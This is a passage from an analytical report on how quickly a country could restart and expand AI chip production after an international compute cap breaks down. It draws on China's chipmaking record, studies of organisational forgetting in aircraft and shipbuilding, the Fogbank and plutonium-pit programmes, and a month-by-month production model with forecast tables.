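Critics replied that Manheim underestimated lithography. SMEE, founded in 2002 to make lithography machines in China, still had almost no market share after 23 years and had not delivered an immersion DUV machine, let alone an EUV one. The critics expected China to lack EUV for at least five more years, and plausibly well into the 2030s. Until then, Chinese fabs would get fewer working chips from each wafer, and those chips would be worse. The critics also doubted that China was outspending its rivals, citing a forecast that it would buy $38 billion of chip equipment in 2025, against about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined. Manheim conceded that the critics were better informed about fabrication.

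China in fact bought $49 billion of equipment in 2025, well above that forecast, but its rivals together still spent more.

The critics have been right about lithography so far. CSIS cited reports that Huawei aimed to produce 5-nanometre chips with its own EUV machine by 2026 and in volume by 2027. According to Chan, a laboratory in Shenzhen has a prototype that is probably years from commercial use. When Reuters described the machine in December 2025, it could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006, and chipmakers did not use the technology in volume until about 2019. China should be quicker, because it knows the method works and has hired people who helped develop it. If it needed half as long, it would have production machines in the early 2030s, roughly when Epoch AI expects them.

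China has made more progress with older machines. SMIC is testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei and SiCarrier. The machine could let SMIC keep adding capacity if ASML stopped selling to China altogether, though it would not let SMIC make better chips than it makes now.

The lack of EUV shows most clearly in chip quality. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC's next process should add only about 20%. On paper, Nvidia's best chip has about 7 times the computing power of Huawei's, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei plans to get around the density limit by stacking one logic die on another, but its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

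Other measures favour China more. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers found a 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100. The memory bandwidth of Chinese chips grew by about 24% a year from 2017 to 2025, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as closing the gap. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by wiring together much larger groups of them.

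The critics' argument is weaker for the number of chips. HBM limits Huawei today, and that shortage has little to do with EUV, since Micron made its first HBM3E without it. CXMT's problems are with stacking, yields and the supply of specialised tools, which time and money tend to solve. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from about 3-fold to 9-fold. On that forecast, lithography becomes the bigger handicap as the memory shortage eases.

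Epoch AI offers a rough and deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China's memory makers process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year, up from a million in 2028. That is growth of 3.5 to 4.2 times a year, faster than world supply has grown since 2024. Huawei's 2030 output would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

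On present evidence, the critics are right about the 2020s. But Manheim's main claim was about 2035 and beyond, and events up to 2026 cannot settle it.

### A restricted industry that never stopped

After a compute cap, the gap between Chinese chipmakers and Nvidia may be the wrong measure, though it is the natural one in a commercial race. In the optimistic scenario, Huawei alone would make about as much computing power in 2030 as the whole world made in 2025. If a treaty had kept everyone else's output at a few million H100-equivalents a year, even the one million that Epoch AI expects from Chinese HBM in 2028 would be a significant amount.

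The Chinese record shows that a state can keep an AI chip industry growing at close to the commercial rate while its rivals withhold the best tools, but China had a good deal of foreign help. Chinese chipmakers bought foreign tools on a huge scale. CXMT hired engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and American and Japanese toolmakers taught it parts of the process. Even the die-stacking that Huawei is counting on for the 2030s relies on imports. Epoch AI lists the foreign suppliers for eight of the production steps, and export controls fully cover only one of those steps. Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, got 45% of its sales from China at the end of 2025, up from 27% in the first half of that year.

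A government that had just broken a treaty might lose all of this at once, including servicing for machines it already owned, much as Fujian Jinhua did in 2018. SMIC's ramp rate of 1.3 is therefore a high estimate for a country in that position, unless it had spent the years of the cap preparing its own toolmakers.

China had an established chip industry when it began expanding AI chip production from a low base. SMIC had been running fabs since the early 2000s, and it kept its advanced lines busy with phone processors when AI chips were scarce. CXMT was making ordinary DRAM in large quantities before it tried HBM, and SemiAnalysis's estimates imply that HBM will take less than a tenth of its wafers in 2026. Both companies could move experienced staff and working equipment to AI products. China therefore resembles the converted state described earlier for an industry after a cap. Its experience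 provides very little evidence about the dismantled state, because its engineers have not stopped making chips at any point since 2019.

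## How much production knowledge is lost during a halt

No country has closed an advanced chip industry for several years and then reopened it, so the evidence on organisational forgetting comes from slowdowns in aircraft and ship production, how fast chipmakers learn, and weapons programmes that governments stopped and later revived.

### Where chipmaking skill resides

An advanced chip passes through more than a thousand production steps, each with a written recipe that specifies such things as gas flows, temperatures and times. Recipes survive a halt as long as somebody keeps the files. The settings for individual machines are harder to preserve. No two machines of the same model behave identically, so engineers adjust each one separately and readjust it as its parts wear. Settings saved before a three-year shutdown are a useful starting point, but the machines will have changed.

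Much of the rest is tacit knowledge. An experienced engineer may see a ring of dead dies on a wafer and know which machine to check first. Toolmakers keep specialists in the plant who have often seen the same fault at other companies. The staff of a working line also share habits that no one person could write down, such as how one shift warns the next about a machine that has started to drift. Employ America, a policy research group, describes process innovation as a hands-on practice that depends on regularly building new lines.

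Intel's engineers were so unsure which details mattered that the company adopted a rule called Copy Exactly. When it moved a process to a new plant, it reproduced everything that might affect the wafers, down to the lengths of pipes and hoses, unless somebody could show that a difference was harmless. A company can do this only while it has a running plant to copy.

The next table shows what would probably be left in each of the three starting states described earlier.

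| Where the skill resides | Running | Converted | Dismantled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written recipes | In daily use | AI recipes on file, ageing | Only what somebody archived |
| Tool settings | Current | Current for logic and DRAM, stale for idle stacking and packaging lines | Gone with the tools |
| Engineers | At work | Mostly at work on other chips | Retired, abroad or in other jobs |
| Supplier teams | At work | At work, except AI specialists | Mostly disbanded |
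| Habits of the line | Intact | Intact for ordinary chips | Gone |

A converted country's losses are concentrated in HBM stacking and advanced packaging, which were also the stages most likely to lack equipment.

### A model of learning and forgetting

Economists treat production experience as a stock. Each month's output adds to it, while a fixed share of the old stock disappears:

experience next month = *δ* × experience this month + this month's output

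Here *δ* is the share of experience that the company keeps each month. Unit cost falls as experience rises:

unit cost = *A* × experience^(−*b*)

*A* is a constant, and *b* determines the learning rate, which is the fall in unit cost each time experience doubles. A learning rate of 20% means that *b* is about 0.32.

Suppose a plant loses 4% of its experience a month and stops production for two years. It keeps 0.96^24, or about 38%, of its experience. With a 20% learning rate, its unit cost on reopening is 0.38^(−0.32) times the old level, or about 37% higher.

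In the same model, the experience of a plant that runs at a steady rate for many years levels off at the equivalent of 25 months of full output. After the two-year halt, about nine months' worth is left. A new plant would need almost a year of full production to learn that much. After 12 months back at full rate, the old plant's unit cost is still 17% above its level before the halt.

### Why chipmakers mostly lose yield

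An aircraft factory that has lost experience needs more hours of work to build each plane. Labour is a much smaller part of the cost of a chip. Most of that cost is the plant and its tools, which cost the same whether or not the dies on a wafer work. Chipmakers mainly learn how to make more of the dies work. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that as much as 90% of a new chip's early output can be faulty, and that experience can bring this below 10%. They also cite an OECD estimate that yield accounted for roughly 80% of the cost of making a common memory chip in 1982.

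If the whole 37% increase in unit cost came from lower yield, a plant where 60% of dies used to work would now have a yield of 44%. It would ship 27% fewer working dies from the same number of wafers. A government in a hurry could pay the higher cost, but it would still be short of chips.

Lost production knowledge also reduces yield more for large dies. In the defect formula used earlier, doubling the number of defects from 0.1 to 0.2 per square centimetre cuts the yield of a 1 cm² phone die from 90% to 82%, but cuts that of an 8 cm² AI die from 45% to 20%. A country could therefore lose more than half of its AI die output while its phone-chip business still looked healthy. Smaller dies would limit the loss, as they have for Huawei, given SMIC's poor yields.

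The effect on finished chips depends on where the loss occurs. The example country that could make 85,000 chips a month had far more logic dies than it needed, so a 27% drop in working logic dies would not reduce its output. A 27% drop in working memory stacks would cut output to about 62,000 chips a month. If packaging yield also fell by 27%, output would be about 45,000.

### How fast aircraft makers and shipyards forgot

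The 4% in the example comes from Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*. Benkard obtained Lockheed's labour records for the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner of which the company built 250 between 1970 and 1984. Direct labour fell to 226,000 hours for the 112th aircraft, about a sixth of the hours the first needed. It then rose to a second peak with the 181st, which Lockheed finished in March 1980.

An ordinary learning curve cannot explain this rise, because workers were still gaining experience with every aircraft. Lockheed's output had varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year as airline orders rose and fell, and the company often could not rehire the workers it had laid off. Its union contract made the problem worse by letting senior workers take over other people's jobs when the workforce grew or shrank. A single opening could move as many as ten people into work that was new to them.

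Benkard tested several other explanations, including a strike in 1977, and none fitted as well as forgetting. His best estimate was that Lockheed kept 96% of its experience each month, or 61% each year. He also found a learning rate of about 36%, much higher than 20%. Together, these two estimates imply that a two-year halt would raise labour hours per aircraft by about 85%.

Estimates for shipyards vary far more. In 1990 Argote, Beckman and Epple studied the American yards that mass-produced Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. They related each yard's monthly output to its labour, its equipment and a stock of experience that could decay. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by kingcnut, quotes the physicist César Hidalgo, who puts the study's estimate of the loss at 15–25% a month. A yard losing 25% a month would have 3% of its experience left after a year.

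In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson used better records, from the US National Archives, to account for changes in the mix of ships and in the workforce. He concluded that forgetting was much smaller than others had reported and "may well be zero". Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimates at 3–6% a month. Thompson had already questioned how much the yards learned in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997). At Calship, one of the largest yards, output per worker rose partly because the yard acquired more equipment and partly because quality fell, so that more ships developed dangerous cracks.

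The table applies each rate to a halt, with a learning rate of 20% throughout.

| Experience lost each month | Left after one year | Left after two years | Unit cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (low end for Thompson) | 69% | 48% | 1.3 times |
| 4% (Benkard) | 61% | 38% | 1.4 times |
| 6% (high end for Thompson) | 48% | 23% | 1.6 times |
| 15% (low end for Argote and colleagues) | 14% | 2% | 3.5 times |

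The lower rates seem more believable. Production records for American armoured vehicles, including the Abrams tank, also show little sign that production knowledge was lost. But applying any of these rates to a closed chip plant is risky. Lockheed never stopped production completely, so Benkard measured what a company loses when it shrinks and then hires again, whereas a complete closure could break up a whole team in a month.

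A forgetting rate of 4% a month is probably too high for a chip plant that kept its engineers. Benkard notes that researchers had found forgetting only in aircraft manufacturing, shipbuilding and service franchises, which all depend heavily on individual workers and lose many of them each year. Chipmakers record far more of what they learn.

### What chipmakers learn from related products

Irwin and Klenow used quarterly shipments of memory chips by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992. They had no data on costs, so they inferred each company's costs from prices and market shares. The learning rate averaged 20% and ranged from 10% to 27% across chip generations. A company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from another company making one, and it learned as much from foreign companies as from domestic ones.

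A later study of the same industry, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found less learning once it accounted for companies making several products at once. It also found that learning was strongest early in a product's life. Newer data on wafer orders from contract chipmakers between 2004 and 2019 imply a learning rate of about 22%. None of these figures measure what happens during a halt.

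The evidence on the converted state, where plants keep making similar chips, is discouraging. In Irwin and Klenow's data, experience with one generation of memory helped little with the next. The effect was marginally significant in two of the seven generations and not significant in the rest. The contract chipmakers learned about 18% as much from a wafer made with a different process as from one made with the same process. Even at Lockheed, which built its two main versions of the TriStar side by side in the same plants, only about 70% of the experience with one version carried over to the other.

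In the forgetting model, these shares determine how much production knowledge a country loses when it converts its plants. Suppose the plants stop making AI chips for two years but make the same quantity of something else.

| Value of the other work as AI-chip experience | Experience left after two years | Increase in unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 37% |
| 18% | 49% | 26% |
| 70% | 81% | 7% |

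Logic fabrication is probably near the bottom row, since phone and AI processors can use the same process and machines. HBM stacking and CoWoS packaging are nearer the top. Workers at a DRAM plant get daily practice at making memory cells, but they learn almost nothing about bonding eight thinned dies into a stack.

Chip plants recover quickly from short interruptions. A fire stopped a production line at Renesas's Naka plant in Japan in March 2021. The line restarted after four weeks and was back at its earlier capacity by late June. Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, lost power in February 2021 and needed about six weeks to return to nearly normal output. Both companies still had their staff, recipes, suppliers and customers, so they mainly had to repair and recheck equipment.

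### Fogbank

The best-known case of lost production knowledge is Fogbank, a secret material in the American W76 nuclear warhead. It sits between the warhead's two stages and helps the weapon reach its intended explosive force. The United States stopped making Fogbank in 1989. When the government decided to refurbish the warheads about a decade later, the original plant had closed. Godsberg's *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* reports that the plant's records were poor and that many of the scientists who understood the process had retired.

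The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* reports that engineers trying to recover the process had a tentative version in March 2007, but the material failed its final tests. That September the nuclear weapons agency made the problem one of its top priorities, but that effort also failed. The agency had a workable process about a year later. GAO found that the agency had spent $69 million on the problem, and that the first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished in September 2008.

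Part of the problem was that the original workers never knew why their process worked. According to a Los Alamos laboratory account cited in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, one of the raw materials had originally contained an impurity that the final product needed, and modern cleaning methods removed it. The engineers could have followed complete records perfectly and still made bad Fogbank, because nobody in the 1980s knew to record the impurity. Intel adopted Copy Exactly to guard against this kind of ignorance.

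Critics of the weapons agency think the Fogbank delay had more to do with management than with lost knowledge. The Arms Control Association blames an unrealistic timetable, weak oversight and disputes over safety, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that poor planning mattered at least as much as the loss of trained staff. GAO's findings partly support them, since the agency had a plan to limit the risk from Fogbank but failed to carry it out properly. Nuclear Watch New Mexico points out that production resumed once officials gave it priority.

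Both explanations can be true. The knowledge had been lost, and better managers would have discovered this earlier. A government reopening a chip line should therefore make trial batches long before it needs the output.

### Plutonium pits

A pit is the hollow plutonium core that starts a nuclear explosion. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made more than a thousand pits a year at its peak, until environmental and safety violations stopped production in 1989. The work moved to Los Alamos, which had made small numbers of pits for tests. Los Alamos produced its first certified pit for the stockpile in 2007, 18 years after Rocky Flats stopped, and made only about 30 over the next few years. It then halted most plutonium work in its main building from 2013 to 2016 for safety reasons.

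The next attempt was for a newer warhead, the W87-1. The government planned to finish the first pit in 2023, and Congress required at least ten in 2024, 20 in 2025, 30 in 2026 and 80 in 2030. Officials admitted in 2021 that they could not reach 80 by 2030, and Los Alamos did not finish the first pit until October 2024.

Forgetting does not explain all of this. Los Alamos had to fit production into a research building and follow much stricter safety rules than Rocky Flats had. The country also had thousands of old pits that still worked, so for most of the period nobody urgently needed new ones. Pits are therefore better evidence of how slowly a government rebuilds production when the need is not urgent than of how much knowledge is lost. But Los Alamos kept its experts and records throughout, and as a small laboratory it was still far from being a factory.

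### British battleships after the naval treaties

The naval treaties between the world wars are the closest historical parallel to a compute cap. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped most battleship construction for ten years, and a second treaty extended the pause to the end of 1936. The treaties allowed Britain two exceptions, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, which it finished in 1927. Britain began its next two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day the treaties permitted.

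By then Britain had fewer specialised suppliers. Mergers had reduced its heavy armour makers from five before the First World War to three. Three companies had once made heavy gun mountings, the huge rotating machines that load and aim a battleship's guns, but only Vickers-Armstrongs remained. Armour was so scarce in the late 1930s that Britain ordered more than 10,000 tons from Czechoslovakia.

Britain was short of capacity more than skill. Its armour in the late 1930s was among the best in the world, partly because metallurgists had kept working on it. The gun mountings caused more trouble. The Admiralty had settled on 14-inch guns in late 1935 so that *King George V* and *Prince of Wales* could be ready in 1940. *King George V* entered service in December 1940, 47 months after work began, while *Iron Duke* had taken 26 months before the First World War. *Prince of Wales* followed in March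 1941. When it fought the German battleship *Bismarck* that May, civilian workers were still aboard to fix the guns, which broke down repeatedly during the battle.

The new ships were bigger than *Iron Duke*, and their four-gun mountings would have been difficult for any company. Britain had also gone to war in the meantime. The extra 21 months therefore cannot measure how much knowledge was lost, though a shortage of experienced designers certainly made the work harder. For a later battleship, *Vanguard*, the Admiralty avoided the problem by using gun mountings that had been in storage since the 1920s.

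The next table compares the plans with the results.

| Programme | Previous production ended | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First refurbished W76 warhead, with new Fogbank | 1989 | September 2007 | September 2008 |
| First W87-1 pit | 1989 at full scale | 2023 | October 2024 |
| *King George V* and *Prince of Wales* | 1927 | 1940 | December 1940 and March 1941 |

None of the three programmes missed its date by much more than a year. The planners had expected most of the rebuilding work and had allowed years for it. An outside analyst should therefore pay more attention to the length of a restart plan than to the chance of delay.

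### Whether weapons knowledge can disappear

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if nuclear weapons design and testing stopped for long enough, a later government would have to reinvent much of the work. They interviewed dozens of weapons designers and concluded that textbooks cover the physics but leave out much of what a designer needs. Computer models of a bomb were only approximations, and designers relied on judgement from earlier tests to decide when to trust them. New designers needed years beside experienced ones to acquire that judgement. In a long enough halt, the people who had it would die without passing it on.

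Their historical evidence was that even well-informed followers were slow to build a bomb. The United States exploded its first bomb in July 1945, a little over two years after opening Los Alamos. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of an American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but did not test its copy until August 1949. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, but Britain still took from January 1947 to October 1952 to produce its own bomb.

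These cases also limit the argument. Shortages of money, uranium and plutonium explain much of the delay in both countries, and both succeeded at their first test. Lost tacit knowledge would slow a determined government but not stop it.

Chipmaking probably depends more on tacit knowledge than bomb design does. A bomb only has to work once, and its makers can test and adjust every part by hand, while a chip plant has to repeat a thousand steps on every wafer. The plant also needs tools and materials from hundreds of companies, each with its own unwritten skills. If a treaty had closed those companies too, no one would be able to build new EUV machines, even if some engineers remembered how to run them.

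### What could speed up recovery

Good production records help most when people are still using them. In the early 1980s, IBM made the same memory chip in Burlington, Vermont, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Its engineers regularly compared the causes of failure at the two plants, and yields rose at both. Similarly, a country could keep one plant running during a cap and use it to retrain staff at the others. In the forgetting model, running a line at 10% of its old rate for two years would reduce the rise in unit cost only from 37% to 30%. This estimate is surely too pessimistic, because the model counts only output, and even a small line keeps its recipes tested and its team together.

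Manufacturers should also lose less production knowledge in a planned halt than in a sudden one. Benkard mentions that Lockheed twice moved production of its P-3 patrol aircraft to another site. The move in the middle of a production run was disastrous, but the one between two runs had very little effect.

Keeping the staff without any production preserves less knowledge, because individuals forget too. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* describes an experiment in which people learned to assemble and take apart a mechanical device, then came back up to 114 days later to do it again. How much they had learned and how long they had been away together explained 71% of the variation in how much they forgot. A task of a few hours is a poor model of process engineering, but the result suggests that a retained team needs regular practice.

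People usually relearn a job faster than they first learned it. The model already includes one form of this advantage, because it gives the reopened plant a year's head start over a new one. The advantage shrinks if the original staff have left. It can disappear if the government asks for a different product, as Britain did with its four-gun mountings, so an old chip design would again be the safer choice.

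Foreign experts can replace some of the missing staff. China's CXMT has already done this by recruiting from the three leading memory makers. TSMC's plant in Arizona was reportedly on track to meet its 2025 production targets (Goldberg 2024), although many observers had expected it to fail because chipmaking depends so heavily on experience. TSMC had trained American engineers in Taiwan and sent experienced staff to Arizona, and it soon reported yields at least as good as those in Taiwan. The planned start of production had slipped by a year, partly because there were too few skilled workers to install the tools.

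A country that had just broken a treaty could not count on this much help. It could still hire engineers if the cap had left chip plants open elsewhere. If the cap had closed every plant, only former industry workers would have the skills, and fewer of them would be available each year.

AI could replace some of the trial and error. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Kanarik and colleagues at the toolmaker Lam Research had engineers and algorithms each look for a recipe for etching deep, narrow holes in a simulated wafer. The best engineer reached the target at a simulated cost of $105,000. The algorithms rarely beat that alone. When an engineer did the rough tuning and an algorithm made the final adjustments, the cost fell by about half.

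Unlike today's AI models, those algorithms started with no knowledge of etching, so AI could probably now do more of the early work as well. It would be especially useful to a country that had kept its recipes and machine logs but lost the people who could interpret them. But AI would not make wafers move through the plant faster. Engineers can check a single step within days by running test wafers through part of the line, but some faults appear only in finished chips. If wafers take four months to finish, three rounds of correcting those faults take a year.

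## Adjusting the commercial rate to forecast a state-directed expansion

Surviving plants, stored tools, stockpiled parts, state money, suppliers and skill affect different parts of a forecast. Stockpiled parts add a fixed number of chips, lost skill lowers yield, and lost suppliers mainly slow later growth. A single correction to the commercial rate would conflate these effects, so the forecast needs a month-by-month model of production.

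### A model with three stages

The model has separate capacities for logic, memory and packaging, because a shortage at one stage can leave the others partly idle.

Each stage has a capacity *C*, measured in the number of chips it can supply parts for in a month:

- before month *r*, *C* = 0
- from month *r* to month *d*, *C* = *K*
- after month *d*, *C* = *K* × *g*^((*t* − *d*)/12)

The country's monthly output *Q*, in H100-equivalents, is then

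*Q* = *h* × *k* × *y* × (smallest *C* + *s*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *t* | Months since the cap ended |
| *K* | Starting capacity of the stage |
| *r* | Month in which the surviving plants first deliver |
| *d* | Month in which new production lines first deliver |
| *g* | Yearly growth factor of the stage after month *d* |
| *s* | Extra packages assembled from stored parts that month |
| *y* | Share of packages that work |
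| *k* | Share of its former yield that the industry still achieves |
| *h* | Computing power of one chip, in H100-equivalents |

Stored parts still need packaging, so *s* can never exceed the packaging places that fresh parts leave free.

All the inputs below are assumptions about the invented country from earlier, which has enough logic dies for 768,000 chips a month, enough memory for 89,000 and enough packaging capacity for 108,000. Its chip is about as powerful as an H100 (*h* = 1). Memory limits production, and 95% of packages work, so the country makes about 85,000 chips a month.

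### From the naive forecast to a realistic one

The naive forecast applies Epoch AI's commercial growth factor of 2.5 a year from the first day. Monthly output is then 2.5 times the starting rate after one year, 6.3 times after two and 15.6 times after three. The next table starts from this forecast and changes one assumption per row, keeping the changes from the rows above.

| Assumption changed | Monthly output, month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Total made in 36 months |
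|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (naive forecast) | 213,000 | 531,000 | 1,328,000 | 16.3 million |
| Old chip design | 157,000 | 291,000 | 538,000 | 8.8 million |
| No new lines under way | 85,000 | 103,000 | 190,000 | 3.9 million |
| Stored tools and empty plants | 99,000 | 183,000 | 339,000 | 5.7 million |
| 2 million stored memory stacks | 120,000 | 183,000 | 339,000 | 6.1 million |
| State priority | 124,000 | 215,000 | 451,000 | 7.1 million |
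| Lost suppliers | 110,000 | 118,000 | 153,000 | 4.3 million |
| Lost skill | 88,000 | 106,000 | 138,000 | 3.7 million |

If chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, as Dean assumed, a country that keeps making the same chip can expand its compute by a factor of only about 1.85 a year (2.5 ÷ 1.35).

H100-equivalents may understate what the country gives up, because they measure 8-bit operations, while AI agents also depend on memory and on the links between chips. Using an index that includes both, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing power grew 2.6-fold.

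One advantage of an old chip design is that production starts quickly if the manufacturing lines are already running. Nvidia went back to making the H200, a chip from 2024, for Chinese customers and had made about 250,000 more by early March 2026, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

The commercial rate comes from an industry that always had plants under construction. A country with none under construction has to wait for new capacity. The table uses assumed lead times of 15 months for new memory-stacking lines and 24 months for a new packaging plant. Memory output starts to rise first, but packaging capacity then limits the country to 103,000 chips a month until the new plant opens.

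If the country has stored tools and empty plants ready, new lines at both stages deliver after nine months. This recovers less than half of what the country lost by having nothing under construction.

**Stored memory.** The stored stacks are enough for 400,000 packages, which yield 380,000 working chips, and the country's fabs already make more than enough dies to go with them. The country uses up the stacks in about a year and a half, so they do not affect output at month 24.

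The state priority row is based on the assumption that state money and compulsion raise growth to a factor of 2.1 a year, the rate at which the number of American military aircraft grew from 1939 to 1944. Taking logic production lines away from phone makers would not help here, because logic is not the limit.

Losing suppliers lowers the growth factor to 1.3, the rate SemiAnalysis expects for SMIC's advanced wafers. This reduction more than cancels the benefit of state priority.

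To account for lost skill, the last row sets yield at 80% of its former level in the first year and 90% after that. This is roughly what Benkard's forgetting rate implies after a two-year halt.

The adjusted total is less than a quarter of the unadjusted one. The old design, the wait for new lines and the loss of suppliers account for most of the reduction, but the size of each step depends on the order in which the adjustments are made. This is because losing suppliers reduces the total far more if the country's chip supply would otherwise have grown quickly.

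### The running, converted and dismantled states

The paths below assume an old design, no stored parts, and suppliers that keep selling, so output can grow by a factor of 1.85 a year. The government has an empty packaging plant but no stored tools. New memory lines deliver in month 15 and new packaging lines in month 17.

The running country makes 85,000 chips a month from the start. The converted country has kept the same equipment, but it makes its first AI chips in month 8 and has lost skill, as shown in the table above.

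| Path | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast: monthly output | 134,000 | 213,000 | 531,000 | 1,328,000 |
| Total made | 650,000 | 1.7 million | 5.8 million | 16.3 million |
| Running: monthly output | 85,000 | 85,000 | 135,000 | 249,000 |
| Total made | 510,000 | 1.0 million | 2.2 million | 4.5 million |
| Converted: monthly output | 0 | 68,000 | 121,000 | 224,000 |
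| Total made | 0 | 270,000 | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Dismantled: monthly output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total made | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dismantled, with a stored pilot line: monthly output | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Total made | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The converted country would make about a sixth as many in three years.

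The country whose chip industry was dismantled makes no chips within three years because it has to build a fab first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that takes three to five years, and wafers then take months to process. Krueger's *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* argues that no individual at TSMC knows how to make the most advanced chips and that only the company as a team can do it. A country could therefore hire many former employees and still have to rebuild the team, which could delay production further.

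The bottom two rows of the table describe a government that keeps one small line in storage and gets it working after two years. It then quadruples its monthly output in a year, far faster than the commercial industry ever grew after 2023, but makes only 52,000 chips in that year. The country that kept production running makes 2.2 million, although its monthly output grows by a factor of 1.85.

Ranking countries by growth factor can also put them in the wrong order when both have real industries. From the first year to the second, the converted country's yearly output rises 3.8-fold and the running country's 1.2-fold, but the running country is ahead at every date in the table. An analyst who saw only the growth rates would worry more about the converted country.

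The naive forecast can also be too low. Suppose the cap had limited the example country to 17,000 chips a month, a fifth of what its plants could make, and the idle lines needed eight months to deliver. In month 8, monthly output would rise to five times the starting rate, while the naive forecast gives 1.8 times. By month 36, output would be about 15 times the starting rate, which matches the naive forecast almost exactly, but only by coincidence. An analyst who relied on that forecast would have badly misjudged the first year.

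A notice period shifts these dates. If the converted country gave the four months' notice that Finke recommends and began retooling only when it gave notice, its first chips would appear four months after the cap ended. The running country might have to keep to its limit during the notice period, but its stock of finished chips would start growing on the day the cap ended.

### Which assumptions matter most

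Under the central assumptions, the converted country makes 270,000 chips in 12 months and 3.3 million in 36 months. The next table varies one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Total after 12 months | Total after 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting capacity at every stage | Half to double | 140,000–540,000 | 1.7–6.6 million |
| Chip design | Old, or 1.7 times the computing power from the same memory | 270,000–460,000 | 3.3–5.6 million |
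| Preparation of new lines | Nothing ready, or tools and plants ready | 270,000–290,000 | 2.8–4.4 million |
| Yearly growth after new lines open | 1.3 to 2.1 | 270,000 | 2.5–3.7 million |
| Skill | Yield halved in the first year and a quarter lower afterwards, or nothing lost | 170,000–340,000 | 2.6–3.8 million |
| Month of the first chips | 10 or 6 | 140,000–410,000 | 3.2–3.5 million |
| Stored memory and matching dies | None, or enough for 400,000 packages | 270,000–580,000 | 3.3–3.6 million |

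Starting capacity matters most at both dates, and the table's range for it is not too wide. Published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differed by a factor of four. Epoch AI's figures for chip sales are mostly uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, even though companies such as Nvidia publish their revenue. A government leaving a cap would have reasons to publish much less than these companies do.

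In the first year, the next most important inputs are the restart date and the stockpile. At six months, the converted country has about 300,000 new chips with the stockpile and none without it. After three years, those two inputs hardly matter, and the forecast depends more on which chip the country can make and how soon its new lines open.

The figure of 1.7 for a newer chip comes from IFP's comparison of Nvidia's H200 with its newer B200. Both can use the same memory stacks, with six in each H200 and eight in each B200. If memory limits production, the stacks for 100,000 H200s could instead supply about 75,000 B200s, which together have 1.7 times the computing power. A country short of memory therefore has a strong reason to risk the newer design if its plants can make it.

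The naive forecast contains only the growth rate, which affects the three-year total less than starting capacity does. The rate matters much more later. After five years, a growth factor of 2.1 gives six times the monthly output of a factor of 1.3. By then, though, the faster-growing country would be using about three-quarters of its logic wafers for AI chips and would soon have to build fabs. Dean expected that kind of limit to slow growth in commercial chip production from a factor of 1.65 to about 1.25 after 2027.

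The table doesn't account for a switch to slower memory, which Huawei made for half of its chips in 2026. The model fixes the number of memory stacks at five per die. The example country has almost nine times as many logic dies as it has memory for, so if it switched to slower memory, it could make several times as many chips as the model predicts.

### How published forecasts treat growth

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of chip output after a compute cap collapses. Forethought's discussion of rebuilding from surviving fabs after Plan A breaks down comes closest, but it does not estimate monthly output. The lack of a forecast is a little surprising because *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a LessWrong post, calls the breakdown of a deal a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects.

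Dean's commercial forecast is the closest in method to the model above, since it also estimates wafers, packaging and memory separately. Berg and Ho's estimate for a national AI project takes commercial chip production as given. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt looked for limits over the next decade and found that skilled people would be the bottleneck, although a large expansion still seemed plausible. This bottleneck is one reason to doubt that state money alone could keep growth above the commercial rate for long.

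Gan's model of a secret advance during a pause leaves out chip plants and simply assumes that computing power doubles every six months.

Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of research at a given level of AI capability. Research capacity therefore doubles every year. After resuming, a follower advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader, which close about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. Since those ideas contribute less as the gap shrinks, closing the last of it depends mostly on the follower's own research, which speeds up as its computing power grows.

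The longer the pause has lasted, the faster that last stretch goes, so the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Nothing visible changes during the pause, because neither country's AI systems advance.

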